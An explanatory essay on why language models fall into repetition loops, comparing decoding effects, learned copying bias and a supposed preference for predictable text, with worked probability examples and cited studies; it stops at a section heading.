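# Repetition Loops in Language Models: Preference for Predictable Text or Mechanical Artifact?

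## What repetition loops are and three ways to explain them

A repetition loop is language model output in which the same sequence of words repeats endlessly, or until the software running the model cuts it off. Loops are one form of degeneration, researchers' term for output that turns repetitive, bland, empty or incoherent even though the model predicts ordinary text well. A well-known example comes from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the model the opening of a mock news story about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2's continuation credits the study to researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, names the university again, and then repeats the name over and over with slashes between the copies.

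Other loops are less exact. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, one of the smaller models got most of the first 47 entries right, then answered "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88, though it still numbered them correctly. The researchers call this a soft loop and word-for-word repetition a tight loop.

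Loops still occur in systems in use in 2026. Lazaridis and colleagues saw them in up to 7 of 8 generations at default settings. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) found that two common open models looped on 21% and 16% of prompts for structured output such as JSON, compared with 0% and 7% of prompts for ordinary prose. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* for developers who use Gemini has a section on repeated tokens, with separate entries for tables, tool calls and plain text.

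Developers train language models to predict text, and a loop is about as predictable as text can be. A looping model might therefore be steering toward text it can easily predict.

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text, by the chain rule:

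P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

and so on for longer texts, where the bar means "given". Any text has a probability under the model in this sense, including text that a person wrote. Each further factor is at most 1, so adding a token can never make a text more probable.

The probabilities come from likelihood training. A training program runs the model over existing text and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token at each position. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this kind of training consequence-blind, because the model's predictions can't affect the text used to score them. Even after a bad prediction, the next position still shows what the human author wrote. A model with no other training is called a base model. Most models that the public uses have been trained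 further.

The model computes a distribution over possible next tokens, and a separate rule, outside the weights, picks one. Researchers call this step decoding. The software appends the token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. This repeats until the rule picks a special end token or the output reaches a length limit. A loop never reaches the end token, so it runs to the limit. In *DharmaOCR*, a paper on models that transcribe scanned documents, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) showed that one looping request can nearly double the computing time for a whole set of requests.

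Greedy decoding always takes the single most probable token. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. The two methods can choose different texts. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4. Many continuations are possible after A, none with a probability above 0.1, while one continuation after B has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding takes A. A beam search that keeps two partial texts extends both, scoring the best continuation of A at most 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the best continuation of B at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the output ended there, beam search would return the text that begins with B.

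Sampling instead draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Three common settings modify the draw:

- Temperature rescales the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Values below 1 favour the leading tokens, and values near 0 come close to greedy decoding.
- Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The set is small when the model is nearly certain and large when it is not.

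The unicorn loop came from a beam search that kept 32 partial texts. Plain sampling from the same model and prompt produced muddled text that didn't loop, in which the unicorns turn out to be cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Users of commercial models cannot always make this comparison. For example, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the sampling settings temperature, top-p and top-k.

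### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible tokens before one is sampled, weighted by their probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. A distribution that puts nearly all the probability on one token has an entropy close to zero.

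The perplexity of a text is 2 raised to the power of its average surprisal per token, measured in bits. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have an average surprisal of 2 bits, so their perplexity is 2² = 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely options at every step. In a loop where each token has a probability of 0.99, the average surprisal is about 0.014 bits and the perplexity is about 1.01. *LoopGuard* (2026), a paper on breaking loops while a model is running, calls this state a "low-entropy repetitive regime".

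Likelihood training lowers a model's perplexity on existing text, but low perplexity on the model's own output doesn't indicate that the output is good. Holtzman and colleagues argue that good output should be about as surprising to the model as human writing is.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

A peaked distribution, a probable output, a repetitive output and a preference for predictability can each occur without the others, but people discussing loops tend to confuse them.

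A next-token distribution is peaked when one token has most of the probability. Peakedness describes a single step, and good prediction often requires it. For example, a model that has learned the university's name should assign high probability to "México" after "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de".

A text can be highly probable without repeating anything. Its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it (the chain rule). When Holtzman and colleagues widened the beam search on the unicorn prompt to 64 or more partial texts, two sizes of GPT-2 stopped at once and wrote nothing. An empty continuation can be more probable than a long one because it has very few factors to multiply, and each factor is at most 1.

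Repetition is visible in the text itself, so a reader can check for it without a model. Human writing contains it too, such as refrains in songs and recurring names in legal documents. Repeated text can also be improbable at the start. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated strings of randomly drawn words, which no model would have predicted on first appearance, and found that their probability rose only as the copies accumulated. They also found that human prose rarely repeats whole sentences back to back, with a rate of 0.02% in a large collection of Wikipedia articles.

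Finally, a model prefers predictability if it produces a token partly because that token makes later text easier to predict. Such a model need not loop, since it could also produce highly predictable text by counting upward from one, reciting the alphabet or quoting a famous speech. A loop alone doesn't prove that a model has this preference, because the same words could have other causes.

### Three explanations of a loop

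Consider the point at which GPT-2 has named the Mexican university twice and is about to name it again.

One explanation is that the loop is a *decoder effect*, caused by the rule for picking tokens. The model may give the repeated name only a slightly higher probability than the alternatives, but a rule that always takes the most probable token will pick that name every time. Some forms of random sampling can also trap the model in a loop. Chen and Wang point out that nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 leaves only one candidate once a token's probability reaches 0.9. Take a loop ten tokens long in which every token stays at 0.99. Sampling from the full distribution completes another copy about 90% of the time and ten more copies about 37% of the time, so the loop eventually breaks. Nucleus sampling removes every alternative, so the loop cannot break. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, written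 for an earlier generation of its models, warns that temperatures below 1.0 may also cause looping. If the decoder is responsible, the same weights should loop much less under a different rule.

The loop may instead reflect a *learned bias*, a tendency in the weights that serves no goal. The main candidate is copying. Names and set phrases recur within a document, so a model that has learned to raise the probability of whatever followed the same words last time will often predict well. Xu and colleagues suspect a shortcut of this kind. Such a bias depends on what the context already contains, not on how predictable the next stretch of text will be. It should show up in the next-token distribution before any decoding rule is applied.

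These two accounts can both be true of the same loop if the weights make the repeated text the most probable continuation and the decoder keeps selecting it. Cardoso and colleagues take roughly that view, attributing degeneration to an interaction between training, the model's internal workings and decoding.

The remaining explanation is *steering toward predictable text*, in which the model raises the probability of the university's name because the text that follows will be easy to predict once the loop is under way. In the example of tokens A and B, suppose that A comes next 60% of the time in human text and B 40%. An accurate model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and its average surprisal at that step is 0.97 bits. A steering model might assign 0.3 and 0.7 because the text after B is easier to predict. It would then predict the current token less accurately, with an average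 surprisal on human text of about 1.25 bits at that step.

Beam search also chose B because of what comes later. But the search procedure made that choice, using probabilities that may have been perfectly accurate, so the result is a decoder effect. Steering, as meant here, would have to be in the weights and distort the next-token distribution itself. The distinction matters for the unicorn story because that loop came from a beam search.

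The steering explanation is appealing because training rewards the model for low surprisal, and surprisal falls almost to zero in a loop, so looping can look like a way to get a perfect score. But it implies two things that the other two explanations do not. If we held the amount of repetition in the context fixed and varied only how predictable the later text would be, the model's probabilities would shift toward the continuation that leads to more predictable text. The model would also favour other kinds of predictable text, such as counting, where there is nothing to copy word for word.

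Four technical papers use "prefer" or "preference" to describe which text has the higher probability. The word can suggest that a model favors predictable text, but this usage leaves open whether the predictability of later text had any effect. Xu and colleagues write that language models have "a preference to repeat the previous sentence", based on their measurement that a sentence's tokens usually become more probable once the sentence has already appeared. Holtzman and colleagues write that GPT-2 models "prefer to stop generating" when the beam is wide, meaning that the empty continuation scored highest. Chen and Wang define a model's "preference for the loop" as the logarithm of the probability of the token that continues the loop divided by the total probability of all tokens that have not yet appeared in the context. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min,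 2025) describes training a model to "prefer" non-repetitive outputs with a method that raises the probability of clean answers relative to looping ones.

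## Why searching for the most probable text gives repetitive or empty output

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss, but its probability is only 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences and only one with 100 heads. Together, the sequences with exactly 40 tails account for 8% of runs, and about 97% of runs have between 30 and 50 tails.

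Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) use this coin in *Locally Typical Sampling* to introduce the typical set, an idea from information theory. A sequence belongs to the typical set if its average surprisal is close to the entropy of the process that produced it. The coin's entropy is 0.97 bits per toss. A sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has that average surprisal, while 100 heads average only 0.74 bits. As sequences get longer, nearly all the probability ends up in the typical set, which often excludes the most probable sequence, the mode.

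If a coin is biased towards heads, its most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, even though each toss is independent. An ordinary sequence would include some tails. Similarly, an ordinary paragraph contains some unexpected words, and a search for the most probable paragraph leaves them out.

Likelihood training doesn't teach a model to make that choice. A model of the coin gets its lowest average surprisal by giving heads a probability of 0.6, not 1. Aboulalaâ (2026) states the general rule in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. The logarithmic score used in likelihood training is strictly proper, so a model gets the best expected score only by giving every outcome its true probability.

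### Greedy decoding, beam search and exact search

Greedy decoding can miss the mode, as it did in the earlier example of tokens A and B. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) reports that developers still use it widely. Beam search can also miss the mode, because it discards nearly all the possibilities. Only exact search is certain to find the mode. Checking every text is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token texts than atoms in the observable universe.

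Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the true mode without scoring every possible text. Each added token lowers a text's probability, so a partial text that is already less probable than some complete text can never become more probable than it. Their program first runs a beam search and records the probability of the result. It then explores the possible texts branch by branch, abandoning a branch once its probability drops below that of the most probable complete text found so far. The method is too slow for everyday use.

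These methods can give very different results with the same model. Riley and Chiang (2022) illustrate this in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* with a unigram model, which gives each word a fixed probability regardless of what came before. Suppose "the" has a probability of 6%, the end token has 4%, and every other word has less. Greedy decoding then writes "the" at every step and never stops. Exact search returns an empty text, which has a probability of 4%. Any longer text is less probable because it must also finish with the end token, so its probability is 4% multiplied by the probability of each of its words. Random sampling produces a jumble of common words.

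A beam search that keeps two partial texts would also return the empty text here, because the end token is its second candidate and nothing at the next step is more probable. GPT-2's output on the unicorn prompt likewise changed from a loop to an empty text as the beam widened.

### What GPT-2 wrote under each rule

Holtzman and colleagues compared decoding rules on a larger scale. They prompted GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) with up to 40 tokens from the start of web documents that were not in its training data, and generated 5,000 passages of at most 200 tokens with each rule. They used the same model to measure the perplexity of these passages and of the human text. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of a phrase of two or more tokens.

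| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
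| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Greedy text averaged about 0.6 bits of surprisal per token, compared with 3.6 bits for human text. Beam search looped less often than greedy decoding, but wider beams produced shorter passages, which had less room for a loop. The number of distinct three-word sequences also stayed very low.

A better search would not have helped, because the model gave human text a much lower probability per token than the passages beam search found. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing keeps moving to less predictable, more informative words. That may be true, but the coin example shows that the most probable outcome can be unrepresentative even when nobody is trying to be informative.

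The pure sampling result is the most relevant to whether models steer toward predictable text. Pure sampling draws from the model's probabilities without altering them, so its output reflects the weights more directly than output from any other rule in the table. If the weights favoured tokens that make later text predictable, the samples should be easier to predict than human writing. They were about 0.9 bits per token harder to predict, and they looped slightly less often.

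Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together receive too much probability. Sampling eventually draws one of them, and the model then continues from a context unlike anything a person would write.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same pattern in newer base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They compared the entropy of the models' own samples with the models' average surprisal on human text. The two should match in an accurate model. As the text went on, the average surprisal on human text stayed level or fell slightly, but the entropy of the samples kept rising. Larger models did hardly any better on prose. At a typical fitted rate, shrinking the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and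 Reasoning* (2026) proves a bound under which even a model with a small error may, in the worst case, have badly miscalibrated entropy in long outputs.

These measurements are evidence against a strong preference for predictable text in base models. They can't rule out a weak one, because errors that add surprisal could hide a bias that reduces it. The measurements also don't apply to models with further training. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, lowers entropy and leaves the largest tuned models with too little.

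### Why cutting off the tail works

Even a small tail of improbable tokens does damage because the software samples a token at every step. If 1% of the probability at each step belongs to tokens that no writer would use there, a 200-token sample has only a 13% chance of containing none of them. Top-k and nucleus sampling both cut off this tail.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that discarding tokens at or below a probability cutoff can remove every impossible token (one with a true probability of zero). Suppose a model never gives a token less than 95% of its true probability. The possible tokens then receive at least 95% of the model's total probability. This leaves at most 5% for the impossible ones, so a rule that keeps only tokens above 5% discards them all. More generally, if the model underestimates the natural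 logarithm of a token's probability by at most δ, a cutoff of 1 − e^(−δ) is high enough to remove every impossible token.

Keeping the guarantee can require discarding most good tokens. If the model gave even one token half its true probability, the cutoff would have to be 50%. Finlayson and colleagues trace some of the errors to the softmax bottleneck. A model computes the scores for its entire vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot represent many distributions exactly.

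The cutoff also has to suit the context, because hundreds of words may fit at one point in a sentence and only one or two at another. A fixed k of 40 excludes suitable words in the first case and admits unsuitable ones in the second, so nucleus sampling varies the number of candidates.

Stricter cutoffs bring the output closer to greedy decoding, and a cutoff that leaves only one token is the same as greedy decoding. In the table, adding a temperature of 0.7 to top-k sampling raised the share of repetitive passages from under 1% to nearly 9%. Across all the rules, that share ranged from 0.22% to 73.66% with no change to the model's weights, so the decoding rule largely determined whether GPT-2 produced a loop.

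### What exact search finds

Stahlberg and Byrne ran their exact search on a model that translated 2,169 English sentences into German. Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences, and a beam search that kept ten partial texts missed it for 57.7%. But exact search produced much worse translations than beam search. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, exact search scored 2.1 and beam search 30.3. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

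The problem was worst for long sentences, and for nearly every one above 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty. When the researchers required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, exact search still often returned translations less than half its length. The model was biased toward short output in general, and the empty translation was the extreme case.

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) applied exact search to LLaMA-7B, a much larger base model with 7 billion parameters. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The rate was lower for two versions trained further on responses to users: 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. When LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer, though the output often just repeated the prompt.

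The researchers then fixed the output length for a translation model and a model that writes short stories. The most probable texts of a given length were nearly always fluent if the length allowed a complete sentence. For one Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable translation was empty, but the most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." The empty translation was only about five times as probable as that sentence.

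So a model's most probable texts are not all degenerate, and good ones may rank just behind an empty one. But exact search required too much computation for outputs longer than 12 tokens, and texts that short leave little room for a loop. For LLaMA, the researchers instead used beam search with a classifier that steered it away from poor responses. Human raters preferred these responses in 55% of cases and those from ordinary beam search in 30.5%. The classifier was trained on general quality scores, so it may have done more than remove degenerate responses.

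### Does a bad mode mean a bad model?

Stahlberg and Byrne think a model that ranks an empty translation first has failed to learn what a translation must do, because an empty translation conveys none of the source sentence's meaning.

Yoshida and colleagues reply that even a perfectly trained model can have a degenerate mode. Imagine that there are 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts for a scientific paper, all equally likely. Now replace each training example, with probability ε, by one of 10 bad texts chosen at random. Each good abstract then has a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text has ε/10. A bad text becomes the mode when

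ε/10 > (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰

which happens once ε exceeds about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰, or 8 in 10³⁰. No realistic collection of text is that clean. If one example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model would have a bad text as its mode, yet someone sampling from the model would see a bad text only once in a trillion draws.

The threshold is lower when more good texts share the remaining probability. For a short sentence with 20 equally good translations, ε would have to exceed 1/3. Long inputs and open-ended requests have more good outputs, which would explain why empty modes are more common with them. In the translation model, the probability of an empty output fell as sentences got longer, but the probability of each good translation falls faster because the number of good translations grows so quickly with length.

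A different kind of noise harms sampling but not the mode. If every word in a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling error, samples from a perfect model will average ten errors, and only about one in 38,000 will have none. The most probable story has no errors, because the correct spelling is the most likely one for every word. GPT-2's unreliable tail harms sampling similarly, though it comes from the model rather than the data.

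The argument shows that a bad mode isn't proof of a modelling error, but not that noisy data produced the empty modes in these particular models. Yoshida and colleagues accept that current models are far from perfect. They do cite a 2018 experiment in which Myle Ott and colleagues added untranslated copies of source sentences to a translation model's training data. Searching for probable translations then produced more degenerate output.

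Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue against judging a model by its mode, the single most probable output, because the mode has so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary". They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models translating between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On text similar to the training data, between 7.2% and 29.1% of sentences, depending on the language pair, had at least one empty translation among their samples. Those sentences had 1.2 empty translations on average. The samples matched human translations reasonably well in length and choice of words, and the beam search results matched them less closely.

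Their alternative is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar to the others on average. This method avoids returning an empty text because it resembles none of the other samples. With 30 samples per sentence, the method did about as well as beam search overall. A single sample did worse, so a model can match human text in its overall statistics and still produce many poor texts.

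*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is a poor choice but considers it more useful to ask why. The two positions are compatible, because a mode can be too rare to represent the model, as Eikema and Aziz say, and also be empty for a specific reason, such as noise in the data or a bias toward short texts.

Readers' ratings also suggest that the most probable text is the wrong target. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate stories and summaries written by people and by models. Ratings rose with a text's probability up to a point and then fell. Highly rated texts tended to have a total surprisal close to the model's entropy, as typicality predicts, while the worst-rated texts were mostly far too probable.

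Locally typical sampling applies this idea to decoding by keeping the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy at that step, which can exclude the most probable token. In story writing, however, it did only slightly better than other sampling rules. Meister and colleagues report average ratings between 4.09 and 4.15 for all the sampling rules they tried, and 4.12 for stories written by people.

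### Why a loop?

Riley and Chiang tested what makes repetition more likely by training systems to translate German TED talks into English from all or part of each sentence. The less of the German sentence a system received, the more translations were possible. Given one whole sentence, the system correctly wrote that newborns in New Delhi now have the life expectancy that the world's richest man had a century ago. Given only the first tenth, it wrote "a child" eight times, separated by commas. Repetition increased steadily as they removed more of the source, but only when the decoder searched for probable output. In 1,000 random samples per sentence, the amount of repetition matched that of human translations.

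Spreading a model's probability over many options does not seem to be enough to cause loops. Riley and Chiang tested this with label smoothing, a change to training that spreads out the probabilities. It raised the entropy considerably but had almost no effect on repetition. They leave open which other property of open-ended tasks is responsible, and suggest that their models may be too insensitive to context.

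In all these experiments, the decoder searched for probable text, so the low perplexity of greedy and beam search output is not evidence that the model itself steers toward predictable text. But the decoder's search for high probability doesn't explain why the most probable continuation is another copy of the last phrase rather than a dull new sentence or the end token. The coin and the unigram model repeat under greedy decoding because their probabilities never change. A language model computes new probabilities after every token, and people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, so an accurate model should usually rank a second copy low. Greedy decoding can loop only if the model's weights cause the copy to rank first each time.

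## Why each repetition makes the next one more probable

Xu and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles and used greedy decoding to have it continue a passage about a lunar crater. The model wrote one sentence about the crater's age, then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and repeated that sentence until the output ended. Xu and colleagues found that the probability of the word "located" rose with almost every repetition.

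The more often a sentence has appeared in the context, the more probable the model makes the next copy. Holtzman and colleagues described this as a positive feedback loop and found it in the vast majority of the phrases they tested, whatever their length, including phrases made of randomly drawn tokens. Later work called it self-reinforcement.

A model that looked only at the previous word could still loop under greedy decoding, but its probabilities would be the same in every repetition. The rise in probability from one repetition to the next means the model is also using text further back.

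### Reading one sentence 100 times

To study the effect apart from decoding, Xu and colleagues gave the model prewritten text instead of having it generate its own. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". Adding more copies of the sentence in front shows how the probability depends on the number of repetitions.

They did this with 1,000 Wikipedia sentences from outside the training data, 1,000 sentences from books, and 1,000 strings of randomly drawn words, repeating each one 100 times. The model had 750 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 Large. For each copy, they calculated three measures:

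- The average token probability is the mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the sentence's tokens in that copy.
- The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens with a higher probability than they had when the sentence first appeared.
- The winner rate is the share of tokens that have both risen in this way and become the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the four tokens of a sentence have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.02 and 0.5 in the first copy, and 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. The average token probability has risen from 0.23 to 0.45, and the rate of increased probability is 100% because all four tokens became more probable. The tokens at 0.6 and 0.9 must rank first, because each has more than half the probability. If other tokens outrank the remaining two, the winner rate is 50%. Greedy decoding would then choose a different token at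 the first step, so it would not reproduce the sentence.

For all three kinds of text, more than 90% of a sentence's tokens had a higher probability the second time the sentence appeared. All three measures kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. One of the random strings began "fría backed rounds Manganiello", and the probability of "rounds" rose with repetition much as the probability of a word in a normal sentence did.

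The effect was stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Wikipedia and book sentences rose in probability faster than random strings and nearly leveled off after only a few copies. Among five groups of Wikipedia sentences sorted by initial probability, those that started higher also ended higher.

These results help explain how greedy decoding gets into a loop even though people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. A loop can start when a new sentence merely begins like the last one, as sentences in an encyclopedia often do, even if a full second copy was improbable beforehand. Once the words "The South Crater" have recurred, the model raises the probability of the word that followed them before. If greedy decoding selects that word, the match gets longer, and a completed copy makes the next one more probable still. Greedy decoding also tends to produce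 sentences with a high initial probability, which reinforce themselves most.

Random sampling interferes with both steps. It produces less probable sentences, and it sometimes picks a word that breaks the match. Xu and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding by Tianxing He and colleagues that a model could recover and write good text after a repetitive opening. Those experiments used sampling, so the new sentence could depart from the old one, leaving the model no matching context to copy from.

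### Does the rise require a goal?

In the 100-copy experiment, the researchers chose every word. The model produced no text and used no decoding rule, so the rise in probability is already present in its next-token distributions and can't be an effect of decoding.

Steering toward predictable text isn't needed to explain this rise in probability either, because a learned bias toward copying would produce it. The experiment doesn't rule steering out, since a model that steered might also give repeated sentences a higher probability.

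The most predictable sentences reinforce themselves most, perhaps because the model favours predictable text, but a fixed preference for copying would have the same result. Suppose each earlier copy adds 3 to the raw score of the matching token, which multiplies its odds by about 20. A token with an initial probability of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4. One copy raises its probability to 83%, and two raise it to 99%. A token that starts at 0.001 gets the same boost but reaches only 2% after one copy and 29% after two. The predictable sentence therefore becomes likely after fewer copies, even though the calculation takes no account of later text.

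### Repetition as evidence

The rise in probability might even be correct. Internet text comes from many kinds of sources, and predicting it well involves inferring from the opening what kind of text it is. An ordinary author would not write the same line five times, so a page with five copies may be spam, a chant or the output of a broken program, all of which are likely to repeat the line again.

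We can quantify this with Bayes' rule. Suppose one text in a thousand comes from a looping source, which repeats its last sentence with probability 0.99, while an ordinary source does so with probability 0.01. A looping source is then 99 times as likely as an ordinary one to produce a repetition, so each repetition multiplies the odds that the source is looping by 99.

| Repetitions so far | Probability that the source is looping | Probability of another repetition |
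|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The last column combines the two kinds of source. After one repetition, for example, it is 0.09 × 0.99 + 0.91 × 0.01, or about 10%. The values rise steeply and then level off just below 99%, the rate at which the looping source repeats itself. Xu and colleagues' measurements have the same general shape.

In this account, something still has to start the loop. The trigger is probably a token that makes the text slightly more repetitive than a person would have made it. Further repetition then becomes more probable because the text no longer looks like ordinary writing.

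Many other errors make a text unlike ordinary writing, but most leave no obvious way to continue. When GPT-2's unicorns turned into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", no particular next word was obvious, and the output became muddled instead of repetitive. Repetition is unusual because it has one obvious continuation, and adding that continuation makes the context even more repetitive.

So a model could make a reasonable prediction at every step and still end up in a loop. Its calculation is the same whether a person or the model wrote the context, so each copy the decoder adds counts as further evidence that the source is repetitive.

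A search over complete texts can also favor a loop, even though it counts the surprisal of the improbable step that starts one. That step adds surprisal only once, while each token in the loop adds less than a token of ordinary text would. Suppose the most probable 200-token passage without a loop has an average surprisal of 1 bit per token, or 200 bits in total. In a loop where each token has a probability of 0.99, 200 tokens have a total surprisal of about 3 bits. A search for the most probable text of that length would therefore choose the loop even if the step into it added 100 bits.

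This account doesn't match the measurements perfectly. Evidence arrives token by token, and a repeated word is stronger evidence of a looping source if it would otherwise have been improbable. If ordinary text would continue with the matching word 10% of the time, then starting from the same odds of one in a thousand, four matching words raise the probability of a looping source to 91%. If the words are random and each has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of appearing, a single match raises it to 98%.

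An ideal reasoner would therefore recognise a repeated random string sooner than a repeated Wikipedia sentence. But Xu and colleagues found that random strings reinforced themselves more slowly. In this respect, their model behaved more like the fixed boost described earlier than like an ideal reasoner. One possible reason is that likelihood training gives a model many examples of copied names and phrases but very few of copied random words.

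### Larger models and image models

If loops start with a mistake, better models should make fewer mistakes and loop less often. Yet looping did not clearly go away between GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, and settings such as nucleus sampling may have hidden some of the remaining loops.

On the inference account, a larger model should be less likely to start a loop. Once the text has become repetitive, though, it should be just as confident as a smaller model about the next copy, because more repetition is then the right prediction. Self-reinforcement in large models is therefore consistent with the account, but it would be evidence against the account if larger models started loops as often as smaller ones.

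The evidence on new loops is mixed. In the GPT-2 measurements described earlier, even a fairly small model rarely looped under pure sampling, at least within 200 tokens. But Cao and colleagues found that a related problem, the build-up of errors in long samples, shrinks very slowly as models grow. Loops also persist in 2026 models. Chen and Wang found more of them in structured output than in prose. This fits the account, because JSON is already repetitive, so a predictor should need less evidence to assign high probability to further repetition.

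A harder objection is that OpenAI's Image GPT generates pictures as sequences, much as a language model generates text, but its pictures don't seem to get stuck in loops. If repetition is a sensible response to a repetitive context, it isn't obvious why it wouldn't happen in pictures too.

This observation comes from informally looking at finished pictures, not from measuring probabilities. Repetition may be harder to notice in an image, where a long run of identical blue pixels could just be sky. A fairer test would repeat an image patch many times and check whether its probability rises, as Xu and colleagues did with sentences. Diffusion models are a weaker comparison because they refine a whole image at once and so have no growing sequence of earlier copies to continue.

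### Would people expect the repetition to stop?

A person who has seen the same sentence 20 times can expect the repetition to stop at some point and still consider another copy very likely. A source that repeats with a probability of 0.99 each time will eventually stop, after about 100 copies on average, but at every point before then, one more copy is by far the best guess. The model has to predict only the next token, not the length of the run.

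People may also start with a much lower expectation of repetition. Someone reading *Moby-Dick* knows that the novel won't start repeating one sentence forever. But a lower expectation mostly delays the conclusion that the source is looping. In the example above, three repetitions multiply the odds of a looping source by 99³, or about 970,000. If looping sources were a million times rarer, a reader would need only about three more repetitions to become equally confident.

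*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) compared people with GPT-2. The researchers took five passages of 52 to 107 words from spoken stories and repeated each one so that it appeared two to four times in a row. The 100 participants saw the words one at a time, for 0.4 seconds each. About every 13 words, the display stopped and showed the last ten words, and participants had ten seconds to type the next one. The researchers gave the same texts to the smallest version of GPT-2, which they had adapted to predict whole words.

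When a passage was repeated, people predicted its words modestly better each time, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after seeing it once. For one 65-word passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy on individual words fell from 0.87 the first time to 0.24 the second and 0.05 the third. Part of that fall is probably because GPT-2's near-perfect accuracy left little variation to compare with people's mistakes.

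Vaidya and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on 100 randomly chosen passages at each of several lengths, from 10 to 570 words. They presented each passage up to 15 times, as the model's context allowed. Perplexity dropped to a nearly perfect level after a few presentations and stayed there.

So people also come to expect words they have seen before, which weakens the claim that only a faulty model would predict another copy. But the study doesn't establish what people would expect in a real loop, because the researchers had told participants that the text would repeat, and nobody saw a passage more than four times. The results mainly show that the model remembers exact wording far better than people do.

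The researchers then tried to make GPT-2's memory fade with time, as human memory does. They added a bias toward recent words to one of the model's 12 layers and adjusted its strength to match people's answers on one passage. On the other passages, the altered model behaved more like people when the text repeated. But when they altered the layer where copying begins, perplexity on stories without repeated passages rose by more than 40%. Altering a later layer made the model more human-like while raising perplexity by about 15%.

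If weakening exact recall makes ordinary text harder to predict, likelihood training will favour exact recall even if the training text contains no loops. The model can then use the same ability to copy a sentence that the decoder has accidentally repeated.

### Training the effect away
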